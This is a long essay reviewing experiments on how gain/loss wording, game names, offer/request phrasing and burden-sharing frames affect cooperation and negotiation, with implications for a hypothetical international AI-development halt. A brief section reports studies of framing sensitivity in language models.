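This fits the idea that people are more willing to gamble when they face losses. If every member must contribute, contributing is risky, because a single refusal wastes everyone else's money. If one contributor is enough, contributing guarantees the prize, while refusing is a bet that somebody else will pay.

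There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. The 2008 working paper by Iturbe-Ormaetxe, Ponti and colleagues, also titled *Framing Effects in Public Goods*, used prospect theory to predict higher contributions under losses at every threshold. The experiment contradicted this prediction at the lowest threshold, but the published article presents the whole pattern as what the theory predicts. Because the theory can accommodate either result, it offers weaker support for a forecast about AI. Ispano and Schwardmann also point out that both groups in this experiment started with the same amount of money, so the loss version made players poorer as well as changing the description.

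An AI halt could resemble either case. If any one developer could cause a catastrophe, every developer has to hold back, and a state that halts alone gives up its progress without becoming safe. Halting is then the risky choice, and describing outcomes as losses might encourage states to take it. But if one state's halt would remove much of the danger, each state may prefer to let the other halt. The agreement then looks more like the game of chicken, and describing outcomes as losses could encourage both states to continue development.

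In *Probability and Magnitude in Public Goods with Gains and Losses*, a conference presentation by Bayona, Bronchal and Jhunjhunwala, players could contribute to changing how likely an outcome was or how large it would be, two things a safety agreement might also do. Players contributed more when facing losses than gains, mainly because they gave more to make a collective loss less likely. They did not give significantly more to make it smaller. This is encouraging for advocates of measures to prevent AI accidents, but it conflicts with the drop in cooperation under real losses in the prisoner's dilemma.

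Negative descriptions do less well in other threshold experiments. Players in Cambodia cooperated more, and reached the threshold more often, when the game was about providing something good than when it was about preventing something bad, even though they expected others to contribute more in the negative version.

In a related experiment, positive and negative appeals for contributions worked about equally well. Policymakers accurately predicted the effect of the positive appeal, but they expected the negative one to reduce contributions slightly, and it raised them by about 20%. Policymakers may therefore be too reluctant to use negative appeals.

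Players' knowledge of the threshold probably matters more than either kind of wording. When experimenters told groups the exact threshold, the great majority reached it. When the threshold was uncertain, most groups contributed far too little to be safe, because players couldn't tell whether their own contribution would make the difference. Nobody knows how much restraint would prevent an AI catastrophe, so the uncertain version is the better comparison.

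### Loss-framed pay and publication bias

Research on pay shows how much a framing effect can shrink when researchers consider all the evidence. An employer can pay a worker 25 cents for each unit produced, up to 100 units, or pay $25 in advance and take back 25 cents for each unit short of 100. The worker earns the same for the same output either way, but if she is loss-averse, she would probably work harder to keep the $25.

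Economists who pooled 26 experiments found that describing outcomes as losses rather than gains raised output by 0.16 standard deviations on average. The estimate was 0.33 in laboratory experiments but only 0.02 in field experiments, most of which took place in schools and workplaces. Laboratory experiments were also smaller, with a median of 114 participants compared with 236 in the field.

Small experiments give erratic estimates, and only the large estimates reach statistical significance. If researchers and journals favour significant results, the published average will be too high. When the economists adjusted for studies that seemed to be missing, the laboratory estimate fell to 0.02. The adjustment can't prove that selective publication inflated the original estimate, since loss-framed pay might work better in a laboratory.

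The economists then ran a larger experiment, in which 268 students counted the 1s in grids of digits under both contracts. Students completed an average of 30.2 grids under the loss version and 29.3 under the gain version. When asked to choose a contract for the next round, 66% preferred the gain version and 22% the loss version. Almost all of the extra output came from those who preferred the loss version. An employer who used the loss version might get slightly more work from some employees but have more trouble hiring.

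The published effects on cooperation may also be too large. Most of de Dreu and McCusker's comparisons had fewer than 20 people under each description, and Ispano and Schwardmann's largest effect came from 66 students and shrank in their second experiment. If journals have been as selective in publishing experiments on cooperation as they seem to have been with experiments on pay, the true effects of describing outcomes as losses are smaller than the published ones.

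## Does the name of a game change how people play it, and why?

In two experiments, changing only the name of a prisoner's dilemma changed cooperation by about 18 and 35 percentage points, even though a name, unlike gain or loss wording, need not draw attention to the payoffs. Other experiments found no effect, or a slight one in the opposite direction. When a name has an effect, it is probably mainly because it changes what players expect of each other, although the evidence for this is weaker than it first appears.

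### The Community Game and the Wall Street Game

In *The Name of the Game*, Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) had 48 male Stanford students play seven rounds of a prisoner's dilemma in pairs. Dormitory assistants had rated each student as likely to cooperate or likely to defect. The researchers called it the Community Game for half the students and the Wall Street Game for the other half. Bernold and colleagues (2023) reviewed such experiments in *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* and reported that cooperation averaged 34.6 percentage points higher under the Community name.

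Liberman and colleagues repeated the study with 40 trainee pilots in Israel, using the names Kommuna Game and Bursa Game (*bursa* is Hebrew for stock exchange). Cooperation was again significantly higher under the communal name. The ratings did not predict who would cooperate in either study, since players with a reputation for cooperating were no more likely to do so than those with a reputation for defecting.

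The raters also underestimated the effect of the name. According to *Paper* (2012), a reader's blog summary of the article, the name changed first-round cooperation by about 30 to 40 points or more, but raters who considered both names predicted a difference of only about 15 to 20.

Ellingsen, Mollerstrom and colleagues (2012), who later ran a larger version of the experiment, point out that the trainee pilots who played expected more cooperation from each other in the Kommuna Game than in the Bursa Game, while their instructors' average predictions did not depend on the name. College students who had not played also failed to foresee the gap in cooperation. Advisers who choose the words for an agreement may likewise fail to foresee how those words affect cooperation.

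These studies were small. Partners reacted to each other's moves, so the averages over seven rounds are based on 24 independent pairs at Stanford and 20 in Israel. The name could also have changed how much selfish players expected to gain in later rounds by cooperating early.

### Later experiments

Five experiments in the review compare a Community name with a name taken from finance: the Stanford study and those by Ellingsen and colleagues, Brandts and Schwieren (2009), de Haan and van Veldhuizen (2015), and Columbus and colleagues (2020).

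| Experiment | Game | Players | Cooperation under the Community name, compared with the finance name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberman and colleagues | Prisoner's dilemma, seven rounds | 48 | +34.6 points |
| Brandts and Schwieren | Public goods game, one round | 93 | −0.5 points |
| Ellingsen and colleagues | Prisoner's dilemma, one round | 448, in four versions | +18.5 points |
| De Haan and van Veldhuizen | Prisoner's dilemma, one round | 52 | −8.9 points |
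| Columbus and colleagues | Prisoner's dilemma, one round | 204 | +10.7 points |

The four later differences average about 5 points, or about 10 if larger studies are given more weight, both well below the original difference. The studies are too different for either average to be a proper estimate, but someone who knows only the Stanford result will overestimate the effect of a game's name.

Most experiments that compared a special name with a neutral description found no significant difference. Rege and Telle found contributions 20.7 points higher under a Community name, but with only 40 players the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Engel and Rand found that people who read a neutral description behaved like those who read a cooperative one, while a competitive description reduced cooperation. If this pattern is typical, a minister might encourage more cooperation by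 dropping talk of a race than by adding talk of mutual gain.

Dufwenberg, Gächter and Hennig-Schmidt found slightly lower contributions when a game had a Community name than when it had a neutral one. Ellingsen and colleagues attributed this to the participants' low opinion of their own community. The word presumably helps only where people associate it with cooperation, and two countries may associate different things with it.

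### Wants, expectations and teams

Ellingsen and colleagues used a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs in Swedish kronor. Each player earned 50 if both cooperated and 20 if both defected. If only one cooperated, that player earned 5 and the other earned 80.

A name could change what players want. Cooperating costs a player 30 kronor and gives the other player 45 if the other cooperates, and costs 15 and gives 60 if the other defects. Anyone who values a krona for the other player at more than two-thirds of a krona for herself will cooperate in both cases. If the word "community" made enough people value the other player's money that much, cooperation would rise even among players who expected nothing in return. People might also want to look generous, and care more about this when the game's name includes "community".

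Alternatively, the name could change what players expect each other to do. Suppose a player dislikes taking advantage of someone who cooperates, and would pay 45 kronor to avoid it. Defecting against a cooperator is then worth 80 − 45 = 35 to her, which is 15 less than the 50 she gets by cooperating. Against a defector, she gets 20 by defecting and 5 by cooperating, so defecting is better by 15. She therefore cooperates if she thinks the other player is more than 50% likely to do so. The monetary payoffs are still those of a prisoner's dilemma, but for two players like her the game is a stag hunt. A name that raised her estimate from 40% to 60% would lead her to cooperate without changing her preferences.

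The remaining explanation is team reasoning, which Bacharach and Sugden developed. Someone reasoning as a team member asks "what should we do?" instead of "what should I do?" She looks for the pair of choices that is best for the group and then does her part in it. In this game, the two players earn a total of 100 kronor if both cooperate, 85 if only one does and 40 if neither does. A name could make players think of the group and so lead them to ask what "we" should do.

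In *Rational Framing Effects* (2022), the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues that a frame can bring out real reasons for an action, and that a person may reasonably value the same action differently under two frames, even when she knows it is the same action. On this view, someone who cooperates after thinking of the players as "we" has not necessarily made a mistake. That depends partly on whether the other players think of themselves that way too.

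Theorists of team reasoning disagree about how much a player's expectations of the others matter. In Bacharach's version, a team reasoner does her part whatever she expects the others to do, so a name should affect her in the same way as a change in what she wants. In a version Sugden proposed, she does her part only if she expects the others to do theirs, which makes team reasoning much harder to distinguish from a change in expectations.

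### Taking away the guesswork

Ellingsen and colleagues tried to separate these explanations in three experiments with economics students in Stockholm. The instructions were neutral apart from the game's name, which was either the Community Game or the Stock Market Game. Each student made a single decision for real money.

In the first experiment, both players chose at the same time. Cooperation was 44.9% in the Community Game and 26.4% in the Stock Market Game. For other students, a computer chose in place of the second player. The computer cooperated as often as real players of the same game had, and the second player received the money without knowing what the game was or what it was called. Cooperation among first players was 28.7% under the Community name and 26.8% under the Stock Market name, a difference small enough to be chance.

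The second experiment tested whether students had cooperated to impress their partners. The second player still had no choice, but now learned about the game and saw what the first player had done. If people cooperate in a Community Game to look good, the effect of the name should have returned. It did not, and cooperation was slightly lower under the Community name.

In the third experiment, with 272 students, the players moved in sequence, and the second mover stated in advance what she would do if the first cooperated and if the first defected. She didn't have to guess what the first player would do, because each answer would count only if the first player had made that move. The name should still have made her more cooperative if it changed what she wanted or made her an unconditional team reasoner, but it should have had no effect if it changed only her expectations.

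Second movers chose almost identically under the two names. First movers didn't differ significantly either, although they still had to guess how the second player would respond. The expectations theory can also explain this. A player who prefers to match cooperation will do so once she has seen it, whatever the game is called. A first mover who understands this can start the cooperation herself, without relying on the name to guess how the other player will respond. When both players move at once, neither can prompt the other by cooperating first, so the name can help them settle on the same choice.

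The results with the computer are harder to reconcile with the theory. The computer cooperated more often in the Community Game, just as real players had. If students cared only about how likely they were to meet cooperation, they should have responded to the name as before, but they didn't. Ellingsen and colleagues suggest that people want to be kind to those who have chosen to be kind, and that students couldn't learn anything from a computer's move about the person who receives the money. Students may also have misjudged how the computer would behave, which the researchers acknowledge but couldn't check because they didn't ask students what they expected.

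The third experiment is less decisive than it looks. Ellingsen and colleagues ran it in 2009, two or three years after the first and after a financial crisis that may have changed what "stock market" meant to students. They also ran it only at the Stockholm School of Economics. In the first experiment, the name had a 14-point effect at that school, which narrowly missed statistical significance, and a 20-point effect at the other college. With about 68 second movers under each name, the third experiment could easily have missed a 14-point effect. They called for a single study comparing simultaneous and sequential play.

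### Other tests of expectations

If names and descriptions work through expectations, they should matter less when one person decides alone, as in the dictator game. Goerg, Rand and Walkowitz (2019), in *Framing effects in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the dictator game*, tested this by comparing giving with taking. Their instructions used neither word and changed only the direction of the transfer. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation was more than twice as high when players could transfer money to each other as when they could transfer the other player's money to themselves, and players also expected more cooperation. In the dictator game, neither generosity nor expectations differed significantly.

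This supports the expectations theory, but players stated their expectations after making their choices, so some may have reported whatever made their own choice look reasonable. There were also only 48 dictators under each description, too few to detect an effect as small as the one Flage found by pooling many such experiments.

In a 2020 working paper, *Social Framing Effects in Leadership*, Cartwright and Drouvelis found a name effect in a game where players moved in sequence, whereas the Stockholm students had shown none in that kind of game. Players contributed more in the Wall Street game than in the Community game, the reverse of the usual result. The difference disappeared once Cartwright and Drouvelis accounted for what players expected of each other and what they thought others expected of them. The researchers concluded that names affect beliefs, not preferences.

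The published article, Cartwright and Drouvelis (2024), *Social framing effects in leadership by example*, reports different results from two studies. Contributions were lowest when the researchers combined the Community name with the plain labels "first mover" and "second mover", mainly because first movers gave less and second movers followed them. Expectations strongly predicted contributions, but contributions still differed between the descriptions after the researchers accounted for expectations. The same researchers' published results therefore do not support the claim that expectations explain the whole effect.

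### Names in repeated play

Bernold and colleagues measured wants and expectations separately in the same people. In 2013 they had 188 participants in Zurich play public goods games in groups of four, with the same payoffs as the game that starts with an empty pot. They called the session the Community Game, the Wall Street Game, the Environment Game or just the Game. The name appeared at the top of every part of the instructions, and participants had to type it into the computer before they could begin.

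When players made a single contribution, the game's name made no significant difference to the amount. They contributed an average of 11.2 of their 20 points under the Community name and 11.5 under the Wall Street name, and they expected about 11 from the others under either name. Players also filled in a table of conditional contributions like the one Gächter and colleagues used, and the proportions of conditional cooperators and free riders did not differ significantly between the names. On average, players in the Wall Street Game offered somewhat more than those in the Community Game, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

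The participants then played ten rounds, and the groups changed after every round. First-round contributions again did not differ significantly, but over all ten rounds players gave an average of 11.2 points in the Community Game, 8.3 in the game with the neutral name and 7.4 in the Wall Street Game. Contributions in the Wall Street Game fell from 10.5 points in the first round to 4.6 in the last. Players' expectations also changed. In both the Community Game and the Wall Street Game, players first expected about 11 points from the others, but over the ten rounds they expected an average of 11.9 in the Community Game and 9.0 in the Wall Street Game.

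The name seems to have mattered most to people who already cared about others' earnings. In the Community Game, these players gave 76% of their points in the first round and still gave 67% in the last. In the Wall Street Game, their contributions fell from 49% to 29%. Self-interested players gave less and less under every name. Bernold and colleagues suggest that the Community name encouraged generous people to keep acting on their preferences whatever the others did, rather than making anyone more generous. These players' expectations of others could then have stayed high simply because they kept seeing high contributions.

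The experiment should be repeated on a larger scale. The researchers ran only two sessions under each name, and because groups kept changing within a session, a few unusually generous or selfish players could influence everyone in it. The significance test for the main comparison treats players as independent, which makes the difference look more certain than it is. When the researchers accounted for which session players were in, and for their expectations and preferences, play under neither name differed significantly from play under the neutral one.

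If the pattern is real, a name's effect would appear late, as the description's effect did in Sonnemans, Schram and Offerman's threshold game. A survey taken on the day two states signed an agreement could miss a difference that emerged months later, after each side had seen how the other behaved.

### A frame that only one side hears

Suppose the minister tells her own parliament that the halt is a joint project, but the rival government doesn't hear about it or dismisses it as meant only for a domestic audience. If names change what people want, her speech should make her own side more willing to halt. If names change what people expect others to do, the speech should have very little effect, because neither side has a new reason to think the other will halt.

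The closest thing to a test is the Stockholm experiment in which only one of the two players knew the game's name, and the name had no effect. But the other player also had no choice to make, and telling that player about the game did not bring the effect back. The missing choice may therefore explain the result better than the missing information does. A cleaner experiment would let both players choose but tell only one of them the name.

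If the expectations theory is right, a mutual-gain frame should work best in a joint public statement, because each government then knows the other has heard it. It should work badly if a minister speaks of a joint project abroad and a race at home, since the rival government can hear both speeches. Wording should matter less if the two states act in stages and can check each other's compliance, because each can then see what the other has done and doesn't have to infer it from the wording.

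### AI agents

AI agents also respond to how a game is described, sometimes far more strongly than people do. *Same Game, Different Story* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an earlier experiment on models that are now several generations old, using rates read off its published charts. GPT-4 never cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma described as a business meeting, but cooperated 98.7% of the time when the same game was described as a conversation between friends. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, though not the latest, on stories about high-stakes risks. It varied whether the story also listed the payoffs as numbers, rather than what the game was called. Listing them reduced the share of choices that were best for the group by 10.6 percentage points on average, and by 15 to 30 points for OpenAI's GPT-5 family. Claude Sonnet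 4.5, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, was barely affected, and Grok 4.1 Fast moved in the opposite direction. Sensitivity also varied widely in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), which asked 82 models to vote in an imaginary life-or-death ballot. One option was safe, and the other would save everyone if most people chose it. The models chose the second option 4.3% of the time when the question stressed that the first was safe, and 68.8% when it stressed that the second could save everyone. For DeepSeek's models, the share rose only from 25% to 35%. Wang and Zhang call the two versions logically equivalent, but each states something that the other leaves the reader to infer, so part of the shift may come from what the models failed to infer. More reasoning doesn't guarantee cooperation either. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman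 Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which used a public goods game without any special framing, OpenAI's early reasoning models contributed an average of 5 to 13 of their 20 tokens, while conventional models contributed 14 to 19.

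## Do negotiators and leaders concede more when a deal is described as a gain?

In most of the experiments so far, players could only choose between options set by someone else. Negotiators can also haggle over terms, reject a proposal or hold out for a better one. In the laboratory, they have generally conceded more and reached more agreements when they saw the terms as gains. But a negotiator who sees the terms as gains may get less than a partner who sees them as losses. Either may also doubt that a deal can benefit both.

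### Settling or holding out

In *The Effects of Framing and Negotiator Overconfidence on Bargaining Behaviors and Outcomes* (Neale and Bazerman, 1985), people played management negotiators in a labour dispute. Some read that further concessions would be losses to the company and that they should minimise these losses. Others read that any concession by the union would be a gain and that they should maximise these gains. If the talks failed, an arbitrator would pick one side's final offer. Negotiators who read about gains conceded more and did better overall.

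Prospect theory explains this by treating a settlement as the sure thing and arbitration as the gamble. Suppose a company can settle for a gain of 5, or go to arbitration for an even chance of gaining 10 or nothing. With the theory's standard estimates, but without its separate adjustment for probabilities, the settlement feels like 4.1 and the gamble like 3.8, so the company settles. If its negotiator sees the same choice as a sure loss of 5 against an even chance of losing 10 or nothing, the settlement feels like −9.3 and the gamble like −8.5, so she chooses arbitration.

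In *Integrative bargaining in a competitive market* (a 1983 working paper, published as a journal article in 1985), Bazerman, Magliozzi and Neale let buyers and sellers of refrigerators make deals with as many partners as they could in a fixed time. Each deal had to settle the delivery time, the discount and the financing. Buyer and seller each earned $4,000 if they met in the middle on all three issues, but $5,200 if each gave way on the issue it cared about less. Some participants saw their net profit for every possible term, while others saw equivalent figures presented as expenses to subtract from a gross profit of $8,000.

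In experiments with this market, people who saw net profits completed more deals and earned more in total, but those who saw expenses earned more per deal. Refrigerator dealers could make up for thin margins by selling more, whereas two states negotiating a halt have only one deal to make. Which result matters more for AI therefore depends on what happens if talks fail. If failure would be a disaster for both states, a frame that makes agreement more likely is worth a somewhat worse share. The time limit also makes the result harder to interpret, since people who saw expenses may have completed fewer deals because they bargained more slowly rather than refused more often.

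The two sides may also think about the deal differently. In *Framing Effects and the Distributive Aspect of Integrative Bargaining*, Bottom and Studt (1993) studied how pairs divided their profits and found that negotiators who thought in losses tended to do better against partners who thought in gains. A government that persuaded itself to see only the benefits of a halt could therefore concede more than a rival focused on what it would give up.

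The difference may not last, because negotiators tend to adopt each other's frame, as de Dreu and colleagues found in 1994. People can also respond to a partner's losses with sympathy. In *Frames of reference and cooperative social decision making* (1992), 56 students made 24 choices about how to divide outcomes between themselves and another person. The students cooperated more when the other person faced losses rather than gains, but only if they themselves faced gains.

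This sympathy seems to depend on the relationship. In *Effects of gain—loss frames on satisfaction with self–other outcome‐differences* (1994), people rated imagined outcomes for themselves and someone else. In a cooperative relationship, people who faced gains preferred equal outcomes to being ahead, and they enjoyed being ahead even less if the other person faced losses. In a non-cooperative relationship, they were as happy to be ahead as to be equal. A mutual-gain message might therefore encourage allies to seek a fair division but have much less effect on rivals.

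### When an even swap looks bad

Negotiators usually have to give something up to get something in return. Kahneman (1992) used the term concession aversion for their reluctance to do so when they weigh their own concessions as losses and the other side's as gains. Under the standard estimates of how people weigh losses and gains, giving up 10 units feels like −17.1 and receiving 10 feels like +7.6, so an even swap feels like −9.5 to both sides.

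To feel that it had broken even, each side would have to receive about 25 units for every 10 it gave up. Suppose two states exchange something, such as access to their safety tests, and each gives up 10 units and receives 20. Both would be 10 units better off, yet both would feel that they had lost. With the lower average loss weight that Brown, Imai and colleagues found, each would still need to receive about 21 units to feel that it had broken even. As in the public goods example, the apparent loss disappears once each side subtracts what it gives up from what it receives, which a mutual-gain frame might encourage.

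Concession aversion should be weaker for things that people hold only to trade. A shopkeeper, for example, doesn't feel a loss each time she sells a loaf of bread. If a government announced a large training run mainly to have something to bargain with, cancelling it might not feel like much of a loss. A run that its companies and generals were counting on would be harder to give up.

A rival explanation for why people ask so much for what they own, according to researchers who have studied buying and selling prices, is that they want to avoid a bad deal compared with some reference price. An owner who values a mug at $5 but knows that shops charge $8 will want more than $5 for it, even if parting with the mug doesn't bother her. If governments resist concessions for this reason, showing them that the terms compare well with what others have conceded would help more than describing the sacrifice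 as a gain.

In one theoretical model, loss aversion even speeds up bargaining and earns the seller more. In that model, the seller makes all the offers and people judge outcomes against what they expected to get. Expectations could matter in a similar way for AI talks, because once two governments expect an agreement, they may start to see its collapse as the loss.

### Offers and requests

A seller can say "I offer you my car for €12,000" or "I request €12,000 for my car". The terms are identical, but the first version draws attention to the seller's car and the second to the buyer's money. *Procedural Frames in Negotiations* (Trötschel, Loschelder and colleagues, 2015) tested in eight experiments whether people concede less when a proposal draws attention to what they would give up. *On Losing Grip and Keeping Sight* (Majer, 2017), a thesis by a member of the team, describes the experiments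 in full.

In the first, 93 students imagined buying or selling four used household appliances. Sellers asked for an average of €244 per appliance when they phrased their proposals as offers of the appliance, and €208 when they phrased them as requests for money. Buyers proposed €148 when they offered money and €168 when they requested the appliance. Both sides therefore drove a harder bargain when they offered what they had than when they requested what they wanted.

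The effect reversed among another 87 students, who received such proposals instead of making them. On a scale from 1 to 7, their willingness to concede or accept averaged 4.5 after an offer and 3.6 after a request for the same exchange.

The researchers then had pairs negotiate face to face or by computer. Fourth-graders traded fantasy cards, students traded oranges for money, and other students played zoo managers exchanging animals. The researchers drew the attention of both people in each pair to one person's property. In the zoo experiment, they did this only by changing whose animals each proposal mentioned first.

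| What the pairs traded | Pairs | Average share of the person whose property was in focus | Average share of the other person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fantasy cards | 26 | 52% | 48% |
| Oranges for money | 36 | 57% | 43% |
| Zoo animals | 35 | 53% | 47% |

The person whose property was in focus conceded more slowly and ended up with more. The result with the children narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance, but the other two results met it. In the zoo experiment, people whose animals came first also said they had thought more about losing them, which statistically accounted for part of their reluctance to concede.

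The effect may also help explain why buyers earned more than sellers in the refrigerator market, a result that Bazerman and colleagues had not predicted. People who haggle over a price focus on the buyer's money, so the buyer is the one who feels the loss. In the orange trades between students, buyers earned €1.18 of the €1.80 available when the talk was about money, but €0.94 when it was about oranges.

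Majer points out that negotiators can make the other side less reluctant to concede by phrasing proposals as offers. For example, a government could offer its safety-test results in return for a halt, instead of requesting a halt in return for its results. However, this wording serves to get the government a larger share, and it also makes that government less willing to concede. All the pairs trading oranges and animals reached an agreement, so the experiments can't show whether offers make a deal more likely.

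A true mutual-gain message would have both sides making offers. The researchers did not test this because they expected each side to be stubborn when making a proposal and more relaxed when receiving one, so the effects would cancel out. They thought stubbornness on both sides could lead to deadlock, or to a better deal if it pushed people to look for trades between issues instead of splitting the difference.

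### Dividing burdens

When an agreement requires the parties to divide something, the outcome that looks equal can also depend on whether they divide a benefit or a burden. Suppose State A uses 140 units of computing power to train AI and State B uses 60, and they agree to use no more than 120 in total. If they treat the 120 units as a benefit to share, an equal split gives them 60 each, so A cuts 80 and B cuts nothing. If they treat the 80 units of cuts as a burden to share, an equal split has each cut 40, which leaves A with 100 and B with 20. A therefore has reason to describe the agreement in terms of sacrifices, while B has reason to describe it in terms of benefits.

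People also bargain differently over losses. Researchers have studied this with the dictator game and the ultimatum game, in which the second player can reject the proposed division and leave both with nothing. In the loss version of the ultimatum game, both players might start with $10 and have to divide a $10 loss. If the second player rejects the proposal, each loses the full $10. If she accepts $6 of the loss, she keeps $4, the same as if she had accepted $4 of a $10 gain.

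*Sharing Losses in Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Cochard and Flage, 2023) pooled 33 studies with 6,951 observations. Dictators left the other player 39% of the money when sharing losses, compared with 28.5% in an earlier review of ordinary dictator games. In fairer comparisons between groups in the same experiment, dictators were only slightly more generous with losses, by 0.18 standard deviations. People proposing divisions in the ultimatum game were also slightly more generous with losses, but the difference was not quite statistically significant.

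People receiving proposals became more demanding, by a larger margin of 0.39 standard deviations. They rejected 31% of proposals about losses, while an earlier review found that people rejected 16% of proposals about gains. These rates come from different sets of experiments, so the true difference could be smaller.

Loss aversion alone would predict the opposite, because rejecting a division of losses means suffering the largest possible loss. Cochard and Flage suggest that people also care more about unfairness when they share losses. For example, a receiver might dislike being a dollar behind the other player half as much as she likes having a dollar. When the players share a $10 gain, their model predicts she will accept any offer of at least $2.50. If thinking about losses doubled only the value she put on money, her minimum would fall to $1.67. If it doubled only her dislike of being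 behind, her minimum would rise to $3.33. The experiments suggest that concern for fairness usually grows more than the value people put on money.

In the 1994 ratings study, people who faced losses were relatively insensitive to differences between their own outcomes and someone else's. The pooled evidence seems more relevant to negotiations because it comes mostly from choices with real consequences and covers many more people.

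For an AI agreement, the receivers' behaviour probably matters more. A state that proposes how to divide the cuts might be a little more generous than if it were dividing permissions to train. But its rival can refuse to sign, and would be quicker to reject the proposal as unfair. If negotiators have to talk about sacrifices, they should take particular care that the sacrifices seem equal. Somewhat encouragingly, non-students left the other player about 12 percentage points more than students did when sharing losses, although none of the players was dividing a burden on behalf of a country.

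Negotiators can also choose whether to move benefits and burdens into a common pool or out of one. In the experiments in *Give and take frames in shared-resource negotiations* (2022), pairs reached worse deals when they had to contribute their own benefits to a pool than when they distributed benefits from it. With burdens, pairs did worse when they had to take them on from the pool than when they could hand over their own. In AI talks, it might therefore be better to ask "which of our inspection costs should the joint body take over?" than "which of the joint body's costs will each of us pay?"

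This is the opposite of what Gächter and colleagues found in public goods games, where people cooperated more when cooperating meant giving. But the tasks differ. Players in those games decided separately how much to give, and the best outcome for the group was obvious. The negotiators had to find good trades between issues, and their reluctance to part with what they owned made this harder.

### Doubts that both sides can gain

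A mutual-gain message also has to overcome the belief that one side's gain must be the other's loss, which negotiation researchers call the fixed-pie assumption. It is sometimes correct, as when two people haggle only over price. But refrigerator dealers who assumed it would have had no reason to look beyond a compromise worth $4,000 each, although $5,200 each was available. Experimenters have weakened the assumption by getting people in a dispute to recognise that an agreement favouring only one side won't work in practice. Governments could apply this to AI, since a state that feels cheated by a halt has less reason to keep to it.

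People can doubt mutual gains even in everyday shopping. Johnson, Zhang and Keil (2018), in *Psychological Underpinnings of Zero-Sum Thinking*, asked Americans recruited online whether each person in 12 ordinary exchanges ended up better or worse off. In one, Sally pays Tony $30 for a shirt. An economist would normally assume that both expected to gain, because both chose to trade. But 88% of participants judged at least one of the 12 exchanges to have no overall benefit, though the average participant gave this answer for fewer than four.

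Participants saw buyers as losing about five times as often as they saw sellers as losing, apparently because buyers part with money. They were even more doubtful about barter, and judged about half of these swaps to have no overall benefit, often because they thought neither side had gained or lost anything. An agreement in which two states each halt if the other does also involves no money, so the public might see it as a pointless swap unless someone explains what each state gets from it.

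A very simple explanation may be enough to help people see the benefit of an exchange. When Johnson and colleagues added a reason for each exchange, such as Sally loving a singer who had worn the same kind of shirt, the share of participants who saw at least one exchange as having no overall benefit fell to 41%. It was 39% when the reason was only that Sally wanted the shirt. The researchers think the reasons prompted people to consider the buyer's point of view. They recruited the groups separately instead of assigning people at random, but the difference is large.

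*Win–win denial* (Johnson, Zhang and Keil, 2021) reported the same pattern across four studies and eight supplementary ones. Many people in the first study doubted that both sides benefit from individual purchases. According to the supplement, 46.5% thought both sides gained from the sale of a bottle of olive oil, and 60.5% thought so of a haircut. Some people may be inclined to think this way about most things. In UBC Psychology's *New research*, an interview about the "zero-sum mindset", the psychologist Götz describes people who overlook or deny the possibility of mutual gain both at work and in their private lives.

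When people judge a deal with an enemy, which nobody in these studies was doing, they also consider who proposed it. Ross and Stillinger (1991) described reactive devaluation, the tendency to think less of a proposal because a rival made it. In an experiment during the Cold War, Stillinger, Ross and colleagues asked American pedestrians about a plan for deep cuts to both superpowers' nuclear weapons. When the researchers attributed the plan to President Reagan, 90% thought it was even-handed or favoured the United States. This fell to 80% when they attributed it to unnamed policy analysts, and to 44% when they attributed it to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

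Maoz, Ward and colleagues, in *Reactive devaluation of an "Israeli" vs. "Palestinian" peace proposal*, found the same reaction to real peace plans. Israeli Jews thought less of their own government's plan when they believed it was Palestinian. They also found that suspicion divided Israelis. Both Israeli Arabs and Jewish "hawks" thought a proposal from a dovish Israeli government was relatively bad for their own people and good for their adversaries, but Jewish "doves" did not.

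The other side's reaction can change what people think of a deal. In *The effect of news coverage concerning the opponents' reaction*, news that the Palestinians had accepted or rejected a concession proposed by Israel affected how Israeli Jews rated it. A minister who announces that the rival government is delighted with a halt could therefore make her own public suspicious.

Reactive devaluation can be rational. If you can't tell whether a deal's terms are good for you, it's useful to know that an opponent likes them. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that the Reagan and George H. W. Bush administrations spoke of "strategic stability", which suggested a shared interest in avoiding nuclear war, while seeking arms limits that favoured the United States. A Chinese official who knew this history might reasonably ask what an American proposal for a mutually beneficial AI slowdown would leave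 unrestricted.

Better wording can't do much about this suspicion, and emphasizing the rival's gains more strongly may even increase it at home. Changing who makes the proposal looks more promising. In the Cold War experiment, people rated the proposal almost as favorably when it was attributed to anonymous analysts as when it was attributed to Reagan, so a proposal from scientists whom both countries trust could get a fairer hearing than the same proposal from either government. Explaining what the proposing state wants for itself might also help, since a rival that knows the motive has less reason to look for a hidden one.

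### Politicians and states

Most of these negotiators were students, but the best direct evidence suggests that experience doesn't make politicians harder to influence. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2018) gave decision tasks to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and compared them with ordinary citizens. The politicians' willingness to take risks depended strongly on whether they read about gains or losses. They were also more inclined than citizens to stick with a policy described as the status quo, and to keep investing in a project because they had already spent money on it.

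The last two tendencies could matter more for an AI agreement than the first. A government that has paid for vast data centres may want to carry on partly because of what it has spent, and if it regards rapid development as the status quo, it will see a halt as the option that needs justifying. Describing the halt as a gain would not remove either obstacle. If safety standards already exist, a minister might do better to describe the halt as keeping them. But the politicians answered hypothetical questions, with no rival to negotiate with and no advisers to point out that two descriptions meant the same thing.

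Political scientists have often used prospect theory to explain the risks leaders take. Levy (1997), in *Prospect Theory, Rational Choice, and International Relations*, discusses several problems with this. The theory describes individuals choosing between simple options with known probabilities, whereas foreign policy usually involves groups, unknown probabilities and an opponent who reacts.

It is particularly difficult to identify the reference point a government uses. A state that leads in AI could compare a halt with the lead it has today, and it would then lose little from an agreement that preserves that lead. It could also compare the halt with the larger lead it expects next year, which would make the same agreement a serious loss. If a researcher infers the comparison from whether the government signed, the theory fits either decision and so can't predict which one the government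 will make. Testing the theory would require evidence from before the decision, such as minutes or private memos, that shows which comparison the government made.

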